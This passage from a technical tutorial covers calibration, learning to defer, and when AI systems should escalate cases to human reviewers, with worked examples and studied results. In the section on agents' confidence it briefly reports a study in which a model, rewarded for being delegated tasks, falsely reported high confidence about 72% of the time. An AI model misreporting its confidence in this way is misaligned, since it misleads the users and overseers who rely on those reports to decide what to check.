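$$-\log s_y - \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log s_\perp.$$

The first term always rewards the right class, and the second rewards deferral only if the expert was right. If class $k$ is right with probability $\eta_k$ and the expert with probability $q$, the rewards have a total weight of $1+q$. The loss is lowest when

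$$s_k = \frac{\eta_k}{1+q}, \qquad s_\perp = \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

Suppose the three classes have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and the expert is right 80% of the time. The ideal outputs are then 0.33, 0.17 and 0.06 for the classes and 0.44 for deferral. Deferral has the largest output, so the case correctly goes to the expert.

Solving for $q$ gives $s_\perp/(1-s_\perp)$, which recovers the 80% in this example. However, $s_\perp$ should never exceed one half, and the softmax allows it to. An output of 0.60 implies that the expert is right with a probability of 1.5. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on half of the CIFAR-10 classes and 20% of the time on the others. The estimate of $q$ exceeded 1 for 39.4% of the test images.

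When reviews are free, the system can still make the right decision with miscalibrated probabilities, because it only has to find the largest output. When reviews have a cost, the system also needs accurate probabilities to judge whether the gain is worth it. If the model is right 72% of the time and the expert 75%, a review gains 3 percentage points. If the system estimates the expert's probability of being right at above 1 and cuts it to 1, the gain appears to be 28 points, so the system would pay for a review that is hardly worth having.

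Verma and Nalisnick replaced the single softmax with separate yes/no classifiers, one for each class and one for whether the expert is right. This is called a one-vs-all loss. The estimate of the expert's accuracy is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g_\perp}},$$

where $g_\perp$ is the network's raw score for deferral, so the estimate always lies between 0 and 1. In the CIFAR-10 simulation, its ECE was 0.030, compared with 0.076 for the softmax estimates after limiting them to 1. It also came much closer to the simulated expert's true error rates on images of skin lesions. Across three other comparisons of accuracy, on skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech, the new loss did about as well as the alternatives or better.

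#### The dispute over softmax

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) replied in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that softmax was not the cause. They proved that any loss of this general form can produce impossible estimates if it is symmetric, meaning that it treats deferral as another class. A symmetric loss forces the class probabilities and the expert's accuracy to share one total, even though the class probabilities alone must add up to 1 and the expert's accuracy can separately be anywhere between 0 and 1.

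Their asymmetric version applies an ordinary softmax to the classes alone and estimates the expert's accuracy as

$$\hat{q} = \frac{e^{g_\perp}}{e^{g_\perp} + \sum_k e^{g_k} - \max_k e^{g_k}}.$$

The denominator leaves out the top class. The result cannot exceed 1, and it is larger than the top class's probability exactly when deferral has the highest raw score. These are the ECEs of the estimated expert accuracy, with impossible estimates limited to 1:

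| Loss | CIFAR-100 | Hate speech | ImageNet-16H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric softmax | 0.187 | 0.040 | 0.229 |
| Symmetric one-vs-all | 0.075 | 0.018 | 0.117 |
| Asymmetric one-vs-all | 0.061 | 0.017 | 0.116 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 0.056 | 0.015 | 0.081 |

The CIFAR-100 expert was simulated, while the other two datasets drew on information from real annotators. The results support the claim that softmax can work well. They give less support to the idea that symmetry explains the size of the errors, because the two one-vs-all losses were almost equally well calibrated on the data from real annotators. Combining softmax with a symmetric loss was much worse than either one-vs-all loss.

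Good calibration also requires good training data and a loss that suits the model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that several of these losses can miss a perfect solution even when the model family contains one. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids the training problem by using a conformal method like the one for cascades. If more than one label remains plausible, the method picks an expert based on which labels each expert tends to confuse, but it doesn't check whether that expert is more likely to be right than the model.

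### How language models decide to escalate

The methods so far use numerical scores to determine whether to escalate. A language model working as an agent often makes this choice itself, in words. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight such models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The four main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. A fifth task, on moral dilemmas, was a side test.

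Each model first made a prediction, then saw it again and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The prompt usually included a hint about how reliable the prediction was, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The researchers varied the hint and plotted how often a model escalated at each level of accuracy. They then fitted a line and took the accuracy at which it crossed a 50% escalation rate as the model's implicit threshold.

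They then removed the hint to infer the model's estimate of its own accuracy. Suppose a model escalates 60% of cases when the hint implies 70% accuracy and 30% when it implies 85%. If it also escalates 30% without a hint, the inferred estimate is 85%. This method assumes that a model responds to its own estimate of its accuracy as it does to a stated one. Some curves of escalation rate against hinted accuracy also rose and fell, so one rate could correspond to several accuracies.

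By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimates were as much as 38 percentage points too low in one loan condition and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

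The implicit thresholds varied even more. The last column gives the cost of an error, measured in escalations, for which each threshold would be right:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
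| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted escalation rate stays above 50% even for predictions that are certain to be right. A model's size and family did not predict its threshold. The two GPT-5 models' thresholds differed by 38 percentage points, and the larger model had the lower threshold.

#### Wrong self-estimates and wrong thresholds

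A model can estimate its accuracy wrongly without having the wrong threshold for acting, or the reverse. Mixtral 8x7B greatly overestimated its accuracy but still had a very high threshold. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was nearly right, but its threshold was too low for any task where an error is much more than twice as bad as an escalation.

Miscalibrated estimates and a wrong threshold can also cancel out. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 0.75. A model that overestimates its accuracy by 0.15 and uses a threshold of 0.90 therefore escalates the right cases. Correcting only its estimates would make it escalate cases that it gets right 80% of the time, which it should handle itself. A caller can avoid the threshold fault by asking the model for a numerical confidence and applying a threshold outside the model,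 but still has to check the calibration.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to correct the threshold by telling two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation. They counted a decision as right if the model acted when the hinted accuracy was above 75% and escalated when it was below:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
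| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen's decisions improved only when it had both the costs and extra reasoning. With extra reasoning alone, it predicted more accurately but escalated less, so its decisions did not improve. The runs with reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 for the others.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers used examples to train Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. Given a hint, the model then decided correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including on the film task, which was not in its training data. Without a hint, its overall score on two of the tasks fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it had not learned to estimate its own accuracy and made up a figure, usually between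 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of four, where such a guess matters most, only 48% to 68% of its decisions were right.

### Agents that overestimate their success

Estimating accuracy is harder when an agent takes many steps before anyone can check the result. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each finished change to the code, without running the tests, and estimated the chance that it worked:

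| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | AUROC | AUROC when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Newer models have replaced all three, but the results show how the two faults affect escalation. Most of Gemini's estimates were close to 100%, so a threshold of 75% would have sent few of its failures to a person. Recalibration would lower nearly all the estimates to about 22%, and the same threshold would then send every change to a person. This would prevent many errors but save reviewers no work, because the estimates hardly distinguish good changes from bad ones.

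Asking the second agent to look for bugs, instead of judging whether the change was correct, reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the bug-finding prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad changes by the same amount. Ordinary recalibration lowered that model's ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the prompt. For the other two models, the prompt lowered the estimates more for bad changes than for good ones, which improved ranking, although 100 tasks were too few to rule out chance.

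Estimates made partway through a task were no more useful for deciding when to step in. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% after a quarter of the steps to 17% after three-quarters, but it fell by similar amounts whether the agent went on to succeed or fail. A team that called in a person whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted many tasks that were going well.

Training on final outcomes can make an agent's confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) rewarded an agent for stating a confidence at each step that matched whether the whole task later succeeded. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to below 0.12. Confidence in the early steps was also better at ranking successes above failures, and the agent did better when it could choose which tasks to carry out.

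An agent's incentives can also affect the confidence it reports. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a language model had access to its true chance of being right and benefited when a user delegated a task to it. When that chance was low and the model's best strategy was always to report high confidence, it did so about 72% of the time. A developer who rewards agents for finishing tasks without help may create a similar incentive.

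Agents can also misjudge the person or model they pass a task to. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a test in which agents could answer astronomy questions themselves or use a specialist model that was worse at them. The agents rarely declined to use the specialist. They may have assumed that a specialist must be better, or they may never have tested their own answers.

In some uncertain cases, the system should ask the user a question instead of passing the case to a reviewer. In the earlier cascade example, neither a stronger model nor a member of staff could resolve a complaint that named no product, but the customer could. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report their confidence in the next action separately from their uncertainty about the request. Half of the test tasks lacked important details. On household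 tasks, the F1 score for asking at the right times was on average 73% higher with separate scores than with a single confidence score, across five models.

### What happens when the system withholds an answer

The escalation rule treats the person's accuracy as fixed, but people may decide differently when they know a system has declined to answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have any combination of the three.

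Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with a model's help. For those six, 125 clinicians saw all the model's predictions. The other 134 saw only some of them, and in place of the rest they read that the model "defers to you". The following results cover only the predictions that the system withheld from the second group, and the matching decisions by clinicians who saw those predictions or worked alone:

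| | Right decisions | Missed treatments | Unnecessary treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Bad predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Bad predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions removed the increase in unnecessary treatments. But clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, significantly more than the 31% they missed when working alone. Diagnoses followed the same pattern. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it was not. Conditions for which the model did show a prediction may also have come to mind more easily.

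Overall accuracy remained 7 percentage points below that of clinicians working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians always did the cases without a model first, so tiredness may also explain part of the gap. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced group also differed in age, sex and profession, so experience may not be the reason.

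Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and added enough right ones to make up about 11% of the total. The study measures how people react to abstention, not how well a calibrated model would choose when to abstain. A real system would show some wrong predictions and withhold more right ones. When estimating $q$, a team should measure reviewers' accuracy on escalated cases with the actual message on screen, because their accuracy without the system may be higher.

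### When there are too few reviewers

Underconfidence sends people cases they do not need to see. In the running example, subtracting 0.10 from every confidence doubled escalations from 300 to 600 per 1,000 cases. Because there were enough reviewers and they made no mistakes, the extra reviews prevented some errors, but too few to justify the added work. When there are too few reviewers, underconfidence can increase the number of errors.

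Suppose reviewers can take only 300 cases and work in order of arrival. The model's answer goes out for the 300 cases they cannot reach. On average, those are 150 cases from the 80% group, 100 from the 60% group and 50 from the 40% group, which together produce 100 errors. Adding the 20 errors in the best group gives 120, compared with 80 for the calibrated system. The total cost rises from 620 to 780 because reviewers spend time on easy cases and miss hard ones that a person should have seen.

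Reviewers might instead rush to get through all 600. If this lowers their accuracy from 95% to 85%, they make 90 errors, and the 20 errors in the best group bring the total to 110. The calibrated system would produce 95, because its reviewers would have time to check 300 cases properly.

Sorting the queue by confidence turns the limit into the kind of quota described earlier, and the number of errors returns to 80 if reviewers are perfect. If reviewers' accuracy varies, the cases with the largest $q-p$ should come first.

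*Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026) describes such a quota for classifying crash records. Setting aside the 30% of records with the least confident predictions for review raised the average F1 score on the rest from 0.522 to 0.573, but hardly changed the share of severe crashes that the model recognized among them. Temperature scaling had lowered the ECE from 0.089 to 0.033, and the paper claims that this made the choice of records for review more reliable. But a fixed quota selects records by their confidence ranking, and a lower ECE alone doesn't show that the ranking improved.

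Systems with almost the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison from *READY or Not* (2026) in which two systems differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. For 10,000 cases, that is 960 more reviews. Since the review policy chose cases by a confidence signal, the difference probably came mainly from how well that signal ranked them.

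A system trained to rely on people can also fail badly when they are not available. In one of the CIFAR-100 tests by Cao and colleagues, the symmetric softmax system had an error rate of 18.7% with no limit on how many images it could pass on, and it passed on about 60%. When it could pass on only 10%, its error rate rose to 59.4%, probably because it had never learned to classify the images it usually passed on. The asymmetric version had a slightly higher error rate without the limit (19.3%), but with the limit its error rate rose only to 22.9%. Teams should therefore test a deferring model at the review capacity they will actually have.

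#### Attention and rare errors

Even when reviewers have time for every case, frequent escalation can make them less careful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity see approval fatigue as a central weakness of human oversight. People get used to confirmation requests and start approving them without looking closely. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that reviewers can gradually lose the skills they need to check the work, and that the loss can go unnoticed until something fails.

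Review can remain difficult as models become more accurate, because errors become rarer and, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes, inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors. Higher volume can also outweigh better accuracy. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

Reviewers' own confidence is not a reliable check either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident in their reviews but missed hidden defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

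*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewers catch. To estimate $q$, a team would also have to include correct answers, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. With costs of 4 and 1, a fall in reviewers' accuracy from 95% to 85% lowers the right escalation threshold from 0.70 to 0.60. So reviewers should receive fewer cases when tiredness makes them less accurate, although a team that notices more errors may be tempted to send them more.

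## Recalibrating, fixing a threshold and monitoring it

The escalation rule compares a reviewer's chance of being right with the system's own. A team can check the system's side only against labelled cases from its own traffic. The order of the work matters, because a case that has helped to fit something can no longer test it fairly:

1. Collect labelled cases from the intended use.
2. Split them into fitting cases, threshold cases and test cases.
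3. Fit a recalibration map on the fitting cases.
4. Choose a threshold on the threshold cases.
5. Try the map and threshold together, once, on the test cases.
6. Monitor the system in use.

### Collecting and splitting the cases

The cases used for recalibration should be a random sample of those the system will receive, scored with the same model version, prompt and options. Old reviews are a poor substitute, even though they already have labels, because reviewers mostly see escalated cases. A recalibration map fitted on them has plenty of data below the threshold and almost none above it, so the reliability diagram has empty bins on the right.

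Wrong labels also distort the map. If 5% of labels are wrong, a group of answers that is really 98% right will look about 93% right. With a threshold of 0.95, the system would escalate the whole group. A second person can independently label part of the sample, and the team can refit the map without the cases where the two labels differ to see whether it changes.

A random split can be misleading if the sample contains near-duplicates. If an outage produces 40 almost identical tickets, the split will put some of them in all three parts, so some test cases will nearly repeat cases used for fitting. The usual symptom is a good test result followed by much worse performance in the first month of use. Keeping each customer's tickets in one part helps, as does using the latest cases for the test.

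With few labels, a team can compare maps by cross-fitting. It divides the fitting cases into five parts, fits each map on four, applies it to the fifth, and repeats until every case has a confidence from a map fitted without it. The team still needs separate cases for the final test.

### Four recalibration maps

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number $T$. If the team saved only the probabilities $p_k$, it can get the same result from

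$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

The fitted $T$ minimizes $-\sum_i \log p^{(T)}_{y_i}$, where $p^{(T)}_{y_i}$ is the probability of the right option in case $i$. Fitting a single number takes few labels, but it can't correct a model that is overconfident on some kinds of question and underconfident on others.

Platt scaling needs only the confidence $\hat{p}$ and whether each answer was right. It fits a slope $a$ and an offset $b$:

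$$g(\hat{p}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\ell + b)}}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}.$$

For a question with two options, temperature scaling is the special case of this map with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. The slope $a$ can become implausibly large when almost all confidences are close to 1, so it is worth checking before using the map.

Histogram binning sorts the cases into bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. With $y_i = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the new value for bin $m$ is

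$$g_m = \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i \in m} y_i.$$

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function $g$ that minimizes $\sum_i (y_i - g(\hat{p}_i))^2$. Both methods can follow a curve of any shape, but they need more labels. With few cases, they can return exactly 0 or 1 because every answer in a small block happened to be wrong or right.

#### A recalibration by hand

Suppose a team has 100 labelled answers to questions with two options, 20 at each of five confidence levels. The average confidence is 0.80, but only 69 answers are right, and the ECE is 0.108. Isotonic regression starts with the accuracy at each level: 0.45, 0.65, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. The third value is lower than the second, so the method pools those two levels. Together they have 25 right answers out of 40, which gives both a value of 0.625. No other neighbouring levels are out of order, so the remaining three keep their observed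 accuracy.

The table compares the four methods on these cases, with one histogram bin per level:

| Raw confidence | Right answers | Temperature ($T$ = 1.76) | Platt ($a$ = 0.73, $b$ = −0.34) | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 9 of 20 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 13 of 20 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.625 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 12 of 20 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 16 of 20 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
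| 0.99 | 19 of 20 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If an error has a loss of 4 and an escalation has a loss of 1, the threshold is 0.75. With raw confidence, the system acts on 60 cases and makes 13 errors, for a total loss of 92. All four maps move the 0.80 level below the threshold. The system then acts on 40 cases and makes 5 errors, which lowers the total loss to 80.

At a threshold of 0.65, temperature and Platt scaling accept the 0.80 level, while isotonic regression and histogram binning reject it. Histogram binning also accepts the 0.70 level. Its choice of the 0.70 level over the 0.80 level probably reflects chance, since the two differ by one right answer. At the 0.90 level, 16 of 20 answers were right, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, and 20 cases are too few to establish that this level belongs above 0.75.

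Isotonic regression and histogram binning also have an ECE of zero on these 100 cases by construction, so an ECE measured on the cases used to fit a recalibration map is no evidence that the map works.

### Jev and Laya

The decision models of autumn 2026 are a practical test of this procedure, because their makers sell or publish them for their probabilities. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) announced Jev, TypeSafe's first model. Almeida calls the training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" and writes that Jev can't hallucinate because it doesn't generate text, though it can still choose the wrong option with high confidence. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, the training aims for answers with a probability of 80% to be right 80% of the time. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists confidence-gated routing among the patterns for building with the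 model.

Laya, which Nandakishore found to be underconfident, is an open model with the same kind of interface.

*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) points out that TypeSafe's evaluation compared Jev with the average of two leading language models instead of with correct answers. Laya's published results came from a version trained on the benchmark's training data. Sharma and colleagues therefore wrote programs that generate new support tickets, phishing emails and similar cases and label them by stated rules. Running Jev on all of TypedBench cost about $5.

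They compare each ECE with a noise floor, because even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero in a finite sample. To find the floor, they keep the model's confidences, randomly mark each answer right or wrong using its confidence as the probability that it is right, and compute the ECE. They repeat this many times. The measured ECE was above the floor for almost every combination of model and question, and was often several times as high.

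A team can't use someone else's test to determine whether its own model is overconfident or underconfident. Jev 1.13 was underconfident on every question in the main calibration tests, while Laya was mostly overconfident on the questions it got wrong. But the leaderboard figures for Jev 1.14 given earlier suggest overconfidence, and TypedBench itself found Jev 1.13 overconfident when judging the intent behind harmful prompts.

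Jev's probabilities were better for ranking its answers than for estimating how often they were right. Its AURC was the lowest or tied for lowest on every question in those tests, but decisions that used its probabilities directly could lead to higher losses than taking its top answer. Suppose Jev gives a ticket a 60% probability of being normal and 40% of being urgent. If treating an urgent ticket as normal has a loss of 2 and the opposite mistake has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.80 for "normal" and 0.60 for "urgent", so the software marks the ticket urgent. If such tickets are really normal 95% of the time, the true expected losses are 0.10 and 0.95, and Jev's top answer, "normal", was the better choice.

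Recalibration would fix this example, but it could make Jev more overconfident on incomplete tickets. When Sharma and colleagues removed the line about the customer's tier, two priority levels fitted each ticket equally well, so Jev's confidence should have been close to 0.5. Jev still gave its top level an average probability of 0.89, and a recalibration map fitted on complete tickets would raise that further. Rewording the priority rule also changed Jev's accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, so a map fitted with one wording may not suit another.

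#### The recipe for Laya

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, demonstrate the procedure on 1,065 synthetic questions that a language model wrote and labelled. The calculations take 21 milliseconds, so the afternoon in the title is for labelling. The first step is to choose the right field to calibrate. Laya returns "answer_confidence", which is the probability of its answer, and "confidence", which for most questions measures how concentrated all the probabilities are. "Confidence" has an ECE of 0.307 when it is read as the probability that the answer is right, compared with 0.072 for "answer_confidence".

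They then group the questions by type and number of options. In the last column, a value above 1 lowers confidence relative to what Laya reports:

| Question type | Cases | Accuracy | Average confidence | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of 3 to 5 options | 681 | 68.7% | 0.633 | 0.75 |
| Choice of 11 or more options | 270 | 72.2% | 0.947 | 4.20 |
| Score with 3 to 5 levels | 89 | 58.4% | 0.667 | 1.03 |
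| Yes/no | 25 | 96.0% | 0.843 | 0.47 |

The pooled ECE is only 0.073, because overconfidence on long lists and underconfidence on short ones partly cancel. The four groups' own ECEs average 0.143. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the pooled ECE to 0.173, because the groups need opposite corrections. Separate temperatures lowered the average group ECE to 0.073 with cross-fitting. That average was 0.099 when Khan and Misri held out each of the seven source datasets in turn, which is a better guide to new traffic. Only the two large groups had errors clearly above the noise floor, so the other groups' temperatures may reflect chance, especially the yes/no temperature, which is based on 25 cases.

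Laya's overconfidence on long lists comes from a temperature setting that enlarges logits that needed shrinking. The settings file specifies a temperature of 0.1006, which would multiply the logits by about ten. The software raises it to 0.5, which still doubles them. The size of the correction is uncertain because the saved probabilities were rounded to four decimals, which turned many into zeros. The fitted temperature ranged from 2.25 to 4.20, depending on how Khan and Misri replaced those zeros. Saving the raw logits avoids this problem.

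Temperature scaling needed 10 labels per group to cut the average group ECE by at least 35% on new cases. Platt scaling needed 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. With 40 or more labels per group, Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling, and with 320 its average group ECE was 0.046, against 0.078 for temperature scaling. These numbers are specific to Laya and this data, but one would expect more flexible methods to need more labels. On the yes/no group, isotonic regression returned 0 or 1 for every case.

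A recalibration doesn't carry over to a retrained model. None of the 30 retrained versions that Khan and Misri examined had a temperature for each group, and 25 had the temperature for choice questions stuck at the maximum of 5. The group temperatures may be missing because the package's fitting tool requires 2,000 cases per group and skips smaller groups without warning.

### Choosing the threshold and testing it once

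A team with reliable probabilities can take its threshold from the costs. A team with a target error rate looks for the lowest threshold that meets it on the threshold cases. Khan and Misri did this for a target of 10% and measured the result on cases they hadn't used:

| Thresholds for Laya | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, raw confidence | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| One threshold, recalibrated confidence | 46.3% | 10.5% |
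| One threshold per group, raw confidence | 45.4% | 10.3% |

With raw confidence, a single threshold had to be high enough to exclude confident errors on long lists, so it excluded nearly everything else too. Using a separate threshold for each group solved this about as well as recalibration did. The temperature barely changes how answers rank by confidence within a group, so most of the benefit comes from treating the groups separately. Recalibration has the practical advantage that the rest of the software needs only one threshold.

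The overall error rate exceeded 10% in all ten repetitions with recalibrated confidence and in six with separate thresholds. This usually happens when searching for the lowest threshold that passes, because some thresholds pass by luck and the search tends to select them.

The loss from this kind of luck can be small compared with the gain from having a threshold at all. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition*, tested GLiNER, a family of small models that mark names of people, places, organizations and products in text. Their confidence ranked marked passages fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.86, but was far too high, with ECEs from 0.24 to 0.47. Chaganti chose a threshold on one part of each dataset and applied it to the rest, over 40 random splits. These are the average F1 scores on WNUT, a set of noisy posts by internet users:

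| Model | Keeping every name | With the chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GLiNER-small | 0.545 | 0.568 |
| GLiNER-medium | 0.452 | 0.585 |
| GLiNER-large | 0.601 | 0.625 |

Most gains across the three datasets were between 0.01 and 0.06. The medium model gained much more, moving from well behind the small one to slightly ahead. It had apparently marked many wrong names with relatively low confidence, and a threshold can remove these without recalibration. The validation and test cases came from the same dataset each time, so the study shows that these thresholds work on new sentences of the same kind. It doesn't test whether a threshold chosen on news would work on social media posts.

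*READY or Not*, the framework behind the earlier comparison of review rates, selects the cheapest review policy that meets the target on development cases, freezes it, and then requires statistical evidence from held-out cases that it still meets the target. If the policy fails, the team needs new cases to test an adjusted version, because reusing the same ones would make them part of the data used to set the threshold. The team can evaluate policies on saved runs as long as the person steps in only after the agent has finished. If an intervention changes what the agent does next, the team has to run the policy live or in a simulator.

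### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A guaranteed threshold accounts for chance variation in the labelled sample. The calculation uses only whether accepted answers are right, so the confidence scores can be on any scale. But right answers must tend to score higher than wrong ones, or few or no thresholds will meet the target.

Suppose a team fixes a threshold in advance and labels 300 cases that pass it, and all 300 answers are right. If the true selective risk is $r$, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-r)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

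$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

A risk above 1% would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper limit on selective risk is about 1%. A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. In general, with $k$ errors in $n$ accepted cases, the upper limit $r$ at an allowed failure rate $\delta$ solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} r^j (1-r)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

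At 70% coverage, a random sample needs about 430 labelled cases to contain 300 accepted ones.

#### Trying several thresholds

The 5% applies to one threshold chosen in advance. Suppose a team tests 20 thresholds on 300 separate cases each, and every threshold has a true risk of 1%. The chance that at least one sample contains no errors is about 63%, and the team would wrongly report that threshold's risk as below 1%. In practice the thresholds share cases, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20 and tests each threshold at 0.25%. The upper limit on risk for a sample of 300 with no errors then doubles to about 2%.

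*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) searches for a threshold by repeated halving, so 1,000 labelled cases require only about ten tests. The method divides the allowed failure rate among the tests, so running fewer of them leaves a larger share for each. On ImageNet, it guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the correct class was among the top five.

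Later methods avoid dividing the failure rate among thresholds. In Learn then Test, a framework by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, a team can fix the order of the thresholds beforehand, from strictest to loosest. The team then tests each at the full failure rate $\delta$ and stops at the first that fails. The search can end on a bad threshold, meaning one whose risk is too high, only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which has a probability of at most $\delta$. Learn then Test therefore limits how often a team ends up with a bad threshold, whereas conformal risk control limits the average risk over many samples.

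#### Certification with 400 labels

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, applied this procedure to models that draw a box around an object described in words. They focus on boxes around the wrong object, which they detect from the model's internal state. But the guarantee covers every box that overlaps too little with the correct one, including loose boxes around the right object.

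They fixed 41 thresholds, from keeping the best 20% of boxes to keeping all of them, and set $\delta$ to 10%. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which got 13.6% of the boxes wrong, they repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits:

| Target risk | Labelled cases | Splits with a certified threshold | Average coverage | Splits in which the true risk exceeded the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 200 | 68% | 38% | 3.7% |
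| 8% | 400 | 91% | 64% | 6.1% |
| 10% | 200 | 79% | 55% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 400 | 98% | 81% | 2.1% |

The average coverage counts a split without a certified threshold as zero. With 400 labels and a target of 10%, the accepted boxes had an average error rate of 7.5%, which is below the target because the guarantee requires a margin. For example, if 320 of 400 boxes pass a threshold, at most 24 (7.5%) can be errors for the test to certify it.

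Starting the search with too strict a threshold can waste the sample. Keeping the best 10% of 400 boxes leaves only 40, and with a target of 8%, one error among them is enough to stop the search. When Cui and colleagues started with the best 10%, they found a certified threshold in only 53%, 21% and 3% of splits for the three models they tried.

Ranking affects coverage but not whether the guarantee holds. With 200 labels and a 10% target, average coverage was 55% with the paper's detector and 7% with the average probability of the coordinate tokens.

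Distribution shift does invalidate it, because the test assumes that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Cui and colleagues set thresholds on the RefCOCO image collection, with a target risk of 8%, and applied them to Objects365. The true risk exceeded the target in 68% and 78% of splits for the two Qwen2.5-VL models, although the method allows this in only 10%. For Qwen3-VL-4B it did so in only 2%, and no one could have predicted this difference from the RefCOCO labels.

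### What to watch in use

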